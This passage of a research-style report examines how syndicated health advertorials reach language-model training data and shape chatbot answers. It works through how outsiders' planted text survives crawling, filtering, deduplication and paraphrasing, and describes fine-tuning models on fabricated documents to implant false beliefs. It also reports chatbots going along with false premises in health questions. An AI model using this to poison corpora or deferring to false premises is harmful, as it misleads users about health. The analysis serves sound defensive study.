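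Counting pages by domain, such as all those from PR Newswire, would miss most syndicated copies, because partner sites publish them at their own addresses. Wettig and colleagues found 14.7 million domain names with no more than a thousand documents each in their corpus, and only about 18,500 with more. An auditor would have to search the text for datelines and source lines, and would still miss copies that had lost them.

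### An inclusion estimate, worked for comments

Graf and colleagues put several of these steps together in one estimate. They wanted to know whether outsiders could get text into a training corpus by posting comments on websites, and they defined the chance of inclusion as

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable}).$$

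A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it. The researchers scanned 181,857 crawled pages and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. The second factor is the 71.9% of planted comments that survived extraction. For the third, they ran the pages through the Olmo 3 filters: 28.8% passed the rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filter, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter, which comes to 5.5%. The result is

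$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or 0.13%. (The introduction to the paper gives 0.15%.) If someone tried to comment on every crawled page, about one page in 750 would carry the comment into the corpus.

The researchers point out that this is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the Olmo 3 documents. The comparison is loose because the first percentage is of crawled pages and the second is of documents left after filtering. The researchers also tested only one pipeline, and they simulated the comments instead of posting them on live sites. Some sites may have defences against automated posting that can't be seen in a saved page.

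Each factor changes for an advertorial. The first is largely what the seller pays for, so it should be close to 1 on sites that automatically publish a wire service's feed. The second should be above 0.719, since extraction software is designed to keep the main text. The third is less clear. Filters score whole documents, so a comment's survival depends mostly on the article above it, while an advertorial's depends on its own style. The estimate also needs a fourth factor for whether the crawler visits the page, because Graf and colleagues started from pages already in Common Crawl.

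One check suggests that their third factor is roughly right as a baseline. The rules and the language filter together kept 11.6% of the comment pages, compared with 15.4% of all documents in *Olmo 3*. Both averages include a lot of foreign-language text and junk, so a competently written English article should have a better-than-average chance of passing these steps, though perhaps not the quality filter.

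Syndication also changes the arithmetic, because a claim can enter the corpus through any copy. Suppose each copy has a chance $p$ of passing every step before deduplication. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ copies passes would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If each copy independently has a 5% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one of 100 copies survives is 99.4%. But the copies share nearly all their text, so a quality filter will tend to accept or reject them together. If they were always all kept or all removed, the chance would stay at 5% however many there were. The actual chance is somewhere between these two figures. Extra copies probably matter most at the crawl, where each site has its own rules for crawlers, and least at the quality filter.

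### How developers remove copies

Exact deduplication, the simplest kind, computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the text of each document and keeps one document for each fingerprint. In *Olmo 3* this removed 67% of the documents that had passed the rules. The method works only if the texts match completely, so two newspapers that print the same release above different footers will have different fingerprints.

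To find near-copies, the software breaks each document into overlapping runs of words. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of runs in two documents, their similarity is the Jaccard index

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the share of all their runs that both contain. Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long. A method called MinHash instead gives each document a compact signature, and the software examines only pairs whose signatures partly agree. With the settings that Lee and colleagues chose, a pair with similarity $s$ becomes a candidate with probability

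$$1 - (1 - s^{20})^{450}.$$

This gives 99.5% at a similarity of 0.8, about 30% at 0.7 and less than 2% at 0.6.

A 600-word release contains 596 runs of five words. If text extraction leaves 30 words of each site's own boilerplate around the release, two copies have a similarity of about 0.91, and the software almost certainly compares them. If it leaves 150 words on each, the similarity falls to about 0.67 and the chance of comparison drops to 12%. Poor extraction can therefore make copies harder to detect. Having many copies partly offsets this, because Lee and colleagues group documents in chains, so two copies that don't match each other still end up in one group if both match a third.

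The Olmo 3 paper describes a near-copy removal step meant to catch documents that appear on several domains and differ only in headers or footers. Syndicated releases closely match that description. The step removed another 23% of documents, keeping the version with the latest crawl date from each group of near-copies.

That choice could affect what a model learns about a product. If a pipeline like this grouped TruHeight's December 2024 release with the Ingredients Insight copy, which omits the trial's sample size, it would keep one of them based on crawl date. If the cuts in the copy made the two too different to group, it would keep both.

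Deduplication doesn't necessarily reduce hundreds of copies to one, either. According to *Olmo 3*, the developers divided the corpus into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each. If the division was random and nothing later compared documents across parts, about 32 of 200 slightly different copies of a release could remain. The developers removed repeated passages separately within 57 parts, so that step would catch only some of the remaining copies. The estimate of 32 is calculated from the paper's description, not from a count of actual releases.

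Deduplication also compares wording, not claims. Chain Drug Review's light rewrite of a TruHeight release would probably match the other copies. The trade-press interview with a TruHeight co-founder would not match any release, even though it made the same claim about height. When journalists rewrite a release in their own words, each article enters the corpus as a separate document, so the claim appears to have several sources.

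### What earlier deduplication missed

In 2021, Lee and colleagues found near-duplicates in corpora whose makers had already tried to remove duplicates. They made up 13.6% of the documents in RealNews, a news corpus, and 3.0% in C4, a broader web corpus. Often the same article had appeared on several news sites with slightly different formatting. In a third corpus, also drawn from news, two copies were identical except that one began with a place name and the other with "(AP)". The makers of RealNews had compared the first 100 characters of each article, so a different dateline was enough to hide a copy. Many of the sites with the most duplicates were content aggregators.

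Lee and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, with and without its duplicates, and had them write text without a prompt. In the output of models trained on the original corpus, 1.6% to 1.9% of tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. Deduplication reduced this roughly tenfold. The researchers listed some of the copied passages and observed that most seemed to come from advertisements. The examples include text about holiday lodges, rent-to-own homes and pressure washing, and one passage appeared 5,497 times in the corpus. The observation about advertisements is an impression from selected samples, none of which advertised a supplement, but the samples do show that stock marketing copy got through the filters of the time in large quantities.

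Deduplication reduced memorization less for the most heavily repeated text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested models on passages grouped by how often they occurred in the original corpus. Of the passages that occurred fewer than 35 times, the model trained without exact repeats reproduced 1.2%, while the model trained on everything reproduced 3.6%. The benefit disappeared beyond about 100 repetitions. The researchers suspected that the deduplication software had missed some copies, since any method fast enough for such a large corpus is imperfect and people can reasonably define a duplicate in different ways.

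A paid release on several hundred sites would fall in the range where that older method failed. The near-copies it missed would also add to memorisation. Schelpe (2026), in *Merlin*, cites a 2024 finding by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye that near-duplicates do so at about 0.8 times the rate of exact duplicates.

Current practice is stricter, and the three deduplication passes in *Olmo 3* cut the number of web documents by 75%. The developers acknowledge that deduplication discards a signal of quality, since earlier research had found that heavily duplicated documents tend to be slightly better. Discarding that signal is useful for paid releases, because the number of copies depends largely on what the seller bought. But the developers then reintroduced some repetition for documents with high quality scores, so an advertorial that scored well could still appear more than once in training.

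### When a model rewrites the corpus

Some developers add another step, in which a language model paraphrases web pages into cleaner prose for training. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives this. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite documents paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and a second model checked the results. When the planted text claimed that one thing was better than a similar rival, the claim survived in 65.3% of 300 documents. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2%. Paraphrasing removes text that looks strange, but it keeps most claims written in normal sentences. (The researchers also trained models on text of this kind, and a later section covers the results.)

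The claims in an advertorial may survive more often than that, because they are the subject of the article rather than a comment beneath it. Their attribution may be lost more easily. The instruction to GPT-4o-mini was to produce high-quality English, with no mention of sources or accuracy. A paraphrase could turn "TruHeight reported a significant increase in height" into a plain statement that the supplement increases height, and it could drop the promotional tone that might have identified the original as an advertisement. The test measured only whether a claim was still present, regardless of whether the rewritten text still said who had made it.

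## How does repeated marketing text become something a model says?

Each time a model trains on a page, the probability of the page's wording rises, by an amount that shrinks as the model gets better at predicting it. The model computes its probabilities from a score for each possible next token. In a simplified picture where training adjusts only these scores, one step changes the score of the token that actually came next by

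$$\Delta z = \eta\,(1 - p),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model had given that token and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. Every other token's score falls in proportion to its own probability. Suppose a model gives "weight" a 10% chance after "green coffee extract helps you lose". A page that continues with "weight" raises the score by $0.9\eta$. Once the probability has reached 90%, another such page adds only $0.1\eta$. In a real model the adjustment falls on parameters that many sentences share, so it also affects similar wordings, and training on unrelated text can wear it away.

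In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues measured how models learn and forget facts. They resumed pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, a forerunner of Olmo 3, and added 120 invented passages to the training text, such as an account of the fortieth government of Mars. Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability it assigned to the passage's facts jumped, then fell as training moved on to other text. Ten exposures, 100 steps apart, raised the probability in stages. Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed, with the model losing about the same share of the gain between 10 and 100 steps after the last exposure as between 100 and 1,000.

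A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from each exposure to a fact than one with 1 billion. But a model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one that had trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that long training helps mainly because the model encounters facts more often. If the gap between exposures is too long, the gain disappears before the next exposure and the model never learns the fact.

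Developers usually shuffle their training documents, so copies of a release published on the same morning end up scattered through training. If 12 documents about a product were spread evenly over 1.5 trillion tokens, at about 4 million tokens a step, the model would be trained on one roughly every 31,000 steps. The experiment followed the invented facts for only about 2,000 steps, so it doesn't show whether a 31,000-step gap is too long for the model to retain what it learned from one document until the next.

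### How many documents does a claim need?

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's accuracy relates to repetition in real web text. For each of thousands of trivia questions, they counted the training documents that named both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the model's lower accuracy on them wasn't simply because they were harder.

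The researchers then deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and trained a new, smaller model on what remained. Accuracy dropped most on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, which suggests that the documents were responsible for the answers. Accuracy could not drop much on questions with few documents, because the original model did poorly on them too.

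These counts probably overstate how many documents a fact needs. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the matched documents by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a cleaner test, in which researchers inserted invented facts a known number of times while pretraining models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Those models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may need fewer exposures. Scale hasn't removed the problem, though. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how models still fail on rarely mentioned knowledge even as average performance has improved.

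So one small brand's release, cut to a few copies by deduplication, may have little effect on a model, but a claim that many sellers share may have more. For example, Applied Food Sciences and the sellers of Pure Green Coffee used the same weight-loss figures, so text from both would strengthen the link between green coffee and weight loss. A model could then repeat the claim about a brand that rarely appears in its training data. This is an inference from how training works, as none of these studies used brands or advertising.

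Several developers may also end up training on the same claims. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of four web corpora built by different groups. The rankings were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. If marketing text follows the same pattern, a developer can't avoid a popular claim just by building a new corpus from the same web.

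Frequent repetition also makes models more likely to repeat popular errors. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an early demonstration, tested models on 817 questions, some of them about health, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The researchers expected this if models learn false answers by imitating human text, because larger models imitate it better. The models were of the GPT-3 generation and the questions were meant to catch them out, so the 58% figure is a poor guide to how truthful today's chatbots are. But the results show that a model that imitates web text more closely can be more likely to repeat a popular error.

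### Do rewrites teach more than copies?

Carlini and colleagues found that a model is more likely to recite a passage word for word if it is heavily duplicated in the training data, but reciting a press release is different from using its claim to answer a question. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) separated the two with biographies of 100,000 invented people. They pretrained small models on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on the other half.

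A model trained on one biography per person, repeated hundreds of times, could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. When the corpus instead had five versions of each biography, with different wording and shuffled sentences, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Rewording alone raised accuracy to 41%, and shuffling the original sentences into five different orders alone raised it to 70%.

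To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal activity. When the model had trained on a single version of the text, the classifiers could rarely identify a person's employer until just before the employer's name appeared. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person. When the model had trained on five shuffled versions, the classifiers could identify the employer from the person's name alone. By analogy, a model trained on one version of a release might complete the release's sentences correctly but fail to produce the claim when a parent asks about the brand. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises other controlled studies with similar findings.

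O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found a similar difference in a more modern model, Qwen3-4B. They taught it invented facts, such as the existence of a metal that melts when it gets cold. Some runs repeated a statement of the fact in two formats, while others used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. They graded the answers both leniently, for containing the fact, and strictly, for using it correctly. Lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones after repetition, compared with 3 to 4 points higher after varied training. Repeating the statement for longer didn't reliably help the model apply or combine the facts.

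O'Neill and colleagues taught a model 20 facts one after another, then tested it on the earlier ones. It answered 1% of the questions correctly if every fact had come as repeated statements, and 46% if every fact had come as varied examples. When they varied how they taught the original fact and the later facts separately, whether the model remembered the original depended on how they taught the later ones. The way they had taught the original fact made no clear difference, so the gap between 1% and 46% isn't good evidence that a reworded claim lasts longer.

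They also found that forgetting can be incomplete. For facts that the model had learned by repetition and could no longer use in any answer, the statement's log-probability kept a median of 69% of its original gain. A model may therefore stop asserting a claim but still rate it as more likely than it did before learning it.

Two other results, both from an experiment by Chang and colleagues, weaken the case that paraphrases work better than exact copies. Exact copies at first raised a fact's probability more than paraphrases did, even when the test used new wording. The gain from copies then faded faster, and after about 2,000 training steps the two gains were roughly equal.

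A model's earlier training also affects whether it can retrieve new facts. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained one small model on facts in five forms, including questions and dialogue, and another on the same facts only as statements. They then trained both models identically on new facts, all written as statements. When asked for the new facts in a list format that neither had seen, the first model got 97.7% right and the second got none. Practice on other facts had taught the first model how to respond to different kinds of request. The practice helped even when the earlier facts were wrong.

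Web training data includes many questions about products, so a model trained on it may be able to answer questions about a new pill without seeing the pill described in several ways. Allen-Zhu and Li found something similar when they mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining. Accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6% with only one biography per person. The transfer has limits. In the study by Jang and colleagues, a possessive wording ("X's capital is") worked only 16.5% of the time even after varied training, and none of their models had more than 1.5 billion parameters.

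*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence of belief, as opposed to recall. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on machine-written news articles, papers and other documents that supported a false claim. One claim was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and won unanimous backing in the US approval process. In one test, they changed how varied the documents were while keeping the total at 40,000. Variety made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but a large difference in tasks where the claim mattered only indirectly.

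These results suggest that models learn more from rewritten releases than from the same number of exact copies, but the gain is mostly in being able to use the claim in new situations. Copies may be enough to make a chatbot say that a supplement works, while rewrites may matter more for a shopping agent that has to act on the claim when no one has mentioned it. The bigger concern with rewrites is probably that they survive deduplication.

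Real rewrites also differ from the paraphrases in these experiments, which kept the fact intact. Chain Drug Review added "According to the company" to TruHeight's claim, and a more thorough journalist may add a sample size or a sceptical expert. Such a rewrite could teach the model that a company made the claim, which is true, rather than the claim itself.

### One critic against many copies

A model's answer also depends on what other documents say about the product. The support ratio is the share of documents that endorse a claim among those that take a side. If $s$ documents support the claim and $c$ criticise it,

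$$r = \frac{s}{s + c}.$$

There is a simple reason to expect the ratio to matter. Suppose that documents answer the question "Does this pill work?" with "yes" in a share $r$ of cases and "no" in the rest. If the model gives "yes" the probability $p$, its average loss is

$$-r \log p - (1 - r)\log(1 - p),$$

which is lowest when $p = r$. A model that fitted these documents perfectly and had nothing else to go on would say "yes" with a probability equal to the support ratio. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) found that models' tendency to repeat unsupported medical claims did follow the ratio more closely than the raw number of supporting documents.

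The table applies the ratio to two invented cases. One is an obscure branded pill. Its maker has paid to syndicate a press release widely, and only one article on the web criticizes the pill. The other is a well-known ingredient that many companies sell and many scientists and journalists have examined.

| Case | Endorse | Criticise | Support ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure pill, before deduplication | 300 | 1 | 99.7% |
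| Obscure pill, after deduplication | 12 | 1 | 92.3% |
| Well-studied ingredient, before | 3,000 | 500 | 85.7% |
| Well-studied ingredient, after | 200 | 400 | 33.3% |

For the ingredient, deduplication changes the balance of opinion because most of the marketing is copied, while most critics wrote their own articles. For the pill, it removes 96% of the endorsements but barely changes the ratio, because so few critics have written about it. Even if only one rewrite survived, the ratio would still be 50%.

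Quality filtering could worsen the imbalance by removing the only article critical of the pill. Suppose a filter keeps each of the 13 remaining documents with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. It has a 70% chance of removing the critical article, but only a 1.4% chance ($0.7^{12}$) of removing all 12 rewrites. In about 69% of cases, the corpus would contain at least one endorsement and no criticism. The real risk may be lower, since a filter will tend to treat similar rewrites alike, and a careful critical article may score higher than the rewrites.

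A high ratio doesn't guarantee a confident answer, either. Thirteen documents are very few by the standards of Kandpal and colleagues, so the model might learn neither the claim nor the criticism. It would then rely on what it has learned about similar pills, which could come from sceptical text about supplements in general or from the marketing of a hundred competitors.

The products most likely to mislead a model are therefore probably those with enough money behind them to generate hundreds of distinct articles, but too little scientific or regulatory attention to generate replies. TruHeight may have been in this position until the FTC announced its case, though nobody has published a count of the articles for and against its products.

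### Training on text that admits it is false

If few critics write about a product, a warning on the advertorial itself might seem a good substitute for their criticism. Slocum and colleagues tested a much stronger warning than any advertiser uses. They put a notice at the top of every training document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A second version added a summary of exactly which parts were untrue, and a third called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

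When the researchers asked models whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the notice and identified the contents as false. Fine-tuning on the documents still implanted the claims. The notices weakened belief in what the researchers call egregious falsehoods, such as a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible claims. Moving the notices into training conversations gave much the same result.

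One change that did work was training the model on conversations with a standing instruction that the claims were false and that the model should pretend they were true. When the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claims. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents. Slocum and colleagues suspect that, in conversations, the instruction led the model to learn the claims as a kind of role-play, separate from how it normally answers.

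An advertising notice on an article may not stop a model from repeating the article's claims to users. Training on the article raises the probability of a claim *given the notice and the other text before it*, but a user's question comes without a notice. The notice protects the user only if the model learns not to make the claim without it, and nothing in the training objective requires that.

This suggests that "sponsored" labels may do little to prevent belief. Most supplement marketing is plausible on its face, and models still believed plausible claims when notices said the documents were false. A "sponsored" label gives a model less reason for doubt than those notices did, because it doesn't say that anything is false. Signs of authority didn't matter much either. Belief hardly changed when Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in their documents with famous ones,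 invented ones or none at all.

The usual disclaimer that the Food and Drug Administration has not evaluated a product's claims has a further weakness, because it tends to come at the end of the page. Models of this kind predict text from left to right, so a disclaimer there can't influence the predictions for the claims above it. The notices in the experiment were at the top, where they had the best chance of working.

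The experiment differs from real advertorials in several ways, and some of these differences favour labelling. The researchers trained on 40,000 documents about one claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Belief typically emerged after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. A paid release makes up a tiny part of a pretraining corpus, and other pages there may criticise it. A notice that fails across thousands of documents about one claim might work better on a dozen articles, but the experiment didn't test this.

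Because some sponsored claims are true, a "sponsored" label should lower a model's confidence in a claim without making the model reject it. A test that records only whether the model ends up believing the claim could miss a modest, appropriate drop in confidence.

Pretraining also gives a model more chances to learn what a label means. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots from two fictitious outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. The training data also included examples of how the chatbots behaved, which matched one outlet's descriptions more often than the other's. The models learned to give the more reliable outlet's version, even when it was right only 75% of the time. A model could in principle learn to discount sponsored health claims in the same way, but it would need labels that survive text extraction and enough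 other documents showing that the labelled claims are often wrong.

The wording of a warning may also matter. In informal fine-tuning tests described on the forum LessWrong, the user gabeorosan found that flatly stating that a document was false had little effect, in line with a recent paper on "negation neglect". Attributing the text to a known fiction author, or adding a credible expert who called it false, reduced belief significantly. The user thinks this is because models have seen framings like these in ordinary text, where a bare denial attached to a document is unusual.

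The post briefly summarizes one person's experiments, so it is weak evidence. If the result holds up, an article that quotes a company and then reports what a regulator or scientist found would protect a model better than a label above the company's own text. BriefGlance's story about TruHeight is one such article.

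## What do existing training sets and models show about health claims?

In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal searched three real corpora for 12 disputed or debunked health claims, each represented by a pair of keywords such as "vaccines" and "autism". They then asked models trained on those corpora about the same claims. They added no text to the corpora, so their results show what ordinary web data contains.

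The corpora were Dolma (2.3 trillion tokens), RedPajama (1.2 trillion) and C4 (0.15 trillion). The matching models were OLMo Instruct for Dolma, Alpaca for RedPajama and Flan T5 for C4. The researchers also tested LLaMA 3.1 Instruct, whose training data isn't public. All four models are small, with 7 to 11 billion parameters.

To find relevant documents, they used WIMBD (short for "What's In My Big Data?"), a search tool from the Allen Institute for AI. Many pages mention two keywords without connecting them, so they kept only documents where the keywords appeared within 200 characters of each other, up to 100 per claim. GPT-4o then labelled each document as supporting the claim, opposing it or unknown. The support ratio ignores the unknowns, but the estimated number of supporting documents includes them in the denominator:

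$$N_{\text{support}} = \frac{n_{\text{support}}}{n_{\text{support}} + n_{\text{against}} + n_{\text{unknown}}} \times \rho_{\text{close}} \times N_{\text{total}}.$$

Here $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of documents with both keywords, and $\rho_{\text{close}}$ is the share of scanned documents with the keywords close together. Suppose 10,000 documents contain both keywords, 20% of those scanned have them close together, and GPT-4o labels 30 documents as supporting, 20 as opposing and 50 as unknown. The support ratio excludes the unknown documents, so it is 30 out of 50, or 60%. The estimated number of supporting documents counts the unknowns in the total, so it is $0.3 \times 0.2 \times 10{,}000 = 600$.

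### Claims about things people buy

Six of the 12 pairs are about treatments that someone sells. Chelation uses drugs that bind metals in the body, Gerson therapy is a regimen of diet, juices and enemas, and MMS ("Miracle Mineral Solution") is a bleach. The table gives each support ratio, with the estimated number of supporting documents in brackets.

| Treatment and condition | Dolma | RedPajama | C4 |
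|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy, arthritis | 66% (330) | 54% (83) | 95% (45) |
| Gerson therapy, cancer | 52% (7,200) | 57% (1,800) | 50% (150) |
| Ivermectin, COVID | 30% (27,000) | 35% (7,700) | none |
| Chelation, autism | 23% (990) | 24% (550) | 44% (45) |
| Chelation, cancer | 20% (780) | 0% (0) | 19% (24) |
| MMS, autism | 6% (120) | 5% (66) | 58% (8) |

C4 has no figure for ivermectin because its makers collected the text before the pandemic.

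The Dolma figures imply about 170 documents against magnet therapy and 63,000 against ivermectin as a COVID treatment. Ivermectin has about 80 times as many supporting documents as magnet therapy, but journalists, doctors and regulators also wrote against it. Magnets for arthritis are more like the obscure pill in the previous section, with modest publicity and few critics.

The percentages are less precise than they look. A ratio of 66% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points if GPT-4o had given all 100 documents a clear label, but the real margin is wider because it put a substantial share in the unknown group. Some of the C4 figures also rest on very little text. The 58% for MMS, for example, corresponds to an estimated eight supporting documents in the whole corpus.

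Keyword searches also miss some documents. A search for "magnet therapy" would miss a page about "magnetic bracelets" that never uses that phrase, even if the page made the same claim.

### When the question assumes the claim

The researchers asked about each claim in two ways. They asked directly whether there was any evidence for it, and they asked questions that assumed it was true, such as "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?" One of the researchers sorted the answers by hand.

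| Answers from the four general models | Denied the claim | Neutral | Supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 85% | 4% | 10% |
| Presupposing question | 54% | 13% | 31% |

If each model answered each question once, there were 48 answers to direct questions and 48 to questions that presupposed the claim, and the number supporting the claim rose from about 5 to about 15. When asked directly, all four models answered that there was no reliable evidence that chelation treats cancer. When the question presupposed that it does, Flan T5 answered that people use chelation for cancer, while the answers from Alpaca and LLaMA 3.1 suggested that it might work before mentioning the lack of evidence. Models with extra medical training still supported the claims in 17% of answers to direct questions and 27% of answers to presupposing ones.

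Advertising could therefore affect a chatbot's answer in two ways. An advertorial may enter the training data, and it may also persuade a reader, who then asks the chatbot how green coffee burns fat rather than whether it does. None of the studies here tracked what people asked after reading an advertisement, but a test that uses only neutral questions would miss this second effect.

### How well does the support ratio predict answers?

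Jia and colleagues scored each answer 0 for a denial, 1 for a neutral response and 2 for support, then added the scores for the two questions. They compared the totals with the corpus figures using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.28 for the support ratio and −0.20 for the estimated number of supporting documents.

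The ratio probably did better because the count mostly measures how famous a claim is. The claim that vaccines cause autism had the most supporting documents in Dolma, about 46,000, but documents against it outnumbered them by more than two to one. Magnet therapy had only 330 supporting documents but the highest ratio. None of the three models with public training data denied the magnet claim or the claim that fluoridated water increases cancer risk, which had a support ratio of 61% in Dolma and 75% in C4.

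But a correlation of 0.28 is weak, and with 12 claims it could easily be chance. It would have to reach about 0.59 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.28, a study would need roughly 100 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The researchers also split the claims by support ratio into a lower and an upper half of six claims each. OLMo's average score rose from 0.33 in the lower half to 0.67 in the upper half, or from two points in total to four. A single answer changing from denial to support could produce that gap. Alpaca's average rose from 0.5 to 1.5, or from three points to nine, which is more convincing but still comes from one small model.

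Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the documents caused the answers. A claim may have few critics because it sounds harmless or plausible, and a model might accept it for the same reason. Targeted medical training probably doesn't explain which claims OLMo and Flan T5 denied, because their developers used no specifically medical datasets to teach them to follow instructions.

An older experiment suggests that models can endorse a claim that almost no text supports. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions*, Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi (2023) tested four systems, including GPT-4, on 1,945 health claims, 166 of which they had invented, such as that a liquid-only diet helps with depression. The systems agreed with 23% to 32% of the false claims already in circulation, but with 49% to 55% of the invented ones.

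The invented claims had probably never appeared in training data, so repetition can't explain the higher rate. One possible reason is that nobody had debunked them. Without text supporting or disputing a claim, a model may rely on loosely related knowledge or agree with the user. So for a new supplement, a lack of criticism could matter as much as the number of advertorials, and a model might endorse the product even if the developer had removed every advertorial from the model's training data.

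### Where the supporting pages came from

Jia and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort Dolma documents into eight types of source and an "other" category, based on each page's URL and first 5,000 characters. The documents that supported disputed claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. Very few came from peer-reviewed research, clinicians' forums or medical encyclopedias. Medical sources weren't scarce in Dolma overall. When the researchers searched it for clinical abbreviations, research papers made up the largest share of documents, with a median of 46% for one set of abbreviations and 33% for another.

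This is what one would expect if marketing supplied much of the support, but it doesn't show how much of the text sellers had paid for. The categories here, like those of Wettig and colleagues, did not include one for paid articles, so these could end up under news, commercial health or personal blogs. Commercial health sites can also publish careful, independent articles, and a blogger may praise magnets without being paid.

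A 600-word release is only about 4,000 characters long, so GPT-4o would often have received the full text, including any remaining dateline or source line. Adding one more category to the same method could have produced a first estimate of the share of paid content.

Duplicates complicate the counts too. The researchers found a "shockingly large fraction" of low-quality and duplicated documents, and suggested that counting unique documents might predict answers better. For advertorials, a count of unique documents shows how many separate texts make a claim, but the total count is needed to show how often the model trained on it.

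### What newer chatbots do with health questions

The models in the study are old and small, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of today's chatbots. People do ask chatbots about these products. In *Public knowledge, attitudes, and perceptions of the use of ChatGPT*, a 2026 survey, 51.4% of participants often or always used ChatGPT for information on vitamins or supplements, and 40.5% for information on weight-loss drugs or supplements.

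*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) is the broadest recent test of how models handle questions that assume a claim is true. It used about 13,000 claims, including the health claims from Kaur and colleagues, to test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The models, run in December 2025, failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, disagreeing with 73.7%. Reasoning improved overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points, and it made the models less likely to give a neutral answer, so their mistakes sounded more certain.

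Only about 15% of the claims came from the health set, and the main results combine them with claims about science and general knowledge. The test also included requests to write an article supporting a claim, and failure rates were highest for the most forceful of these, at 37% to 70%. A model that complies with such a request may just be following instructions, which isn't belief in the sense used here.

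For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1,100 real patients' questions from a medical forum on Reddit. In each case, a clinician had corrected a false assumption in the question instead of simply answering it. They tested five models on 100 of the questions. GPT-5 addressed at least one false assumption in 88% of cases, but in 73% it still gave the advice the patient had asked for. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 78% and 60%.

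In one example, a woman with diabetes asked how to remove a splinter from a red, injured toe. GPT-5 generated a warning about infection, then instructions for removing the splinter. Even when the models were given a list of the false assumptions, Claude's responses accommodated them in 33% of cases and GPT-5's in 60%.

Few of these questions are likely to be about marketed products, but the same pattern would matter for supplements. A chatbot might correctly say that the evidence for a height supplement is weak, then explain what dose to give a child. A test that checked only for the warning would pass this answer.

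BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes an audit in which researchers asked five chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance in February 2025. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that 49.6% of the audit's 250 answers were problematic, and 19.6% were highly so. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition.

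Companies market heavily in those three weaker areas, while scientists and health agencies have written a great deal about vaccines and cancer. The result therefore fits the idea that criticism in the training data protects a model, though the audit didn't examine any training data. The researchers also designed the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice, which they acknowledged may have inflated the error rate.

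### Two audits of supplement answers

The most detailed figures on supplements come from Japan. In *Validity and reliability of ChatGPT's responses on dietary supplements in Japan*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o whether each of 30 best-selling supplements was effective against six conditions, including cancer, obesity and joint pain. GPT-4 called the supplement effective in 11% of its answers and GPT-4o in 10%. Two physicians compared the answers with published evidence and judged 56% of GPT-4's and 59% of GPT-4o's correct.

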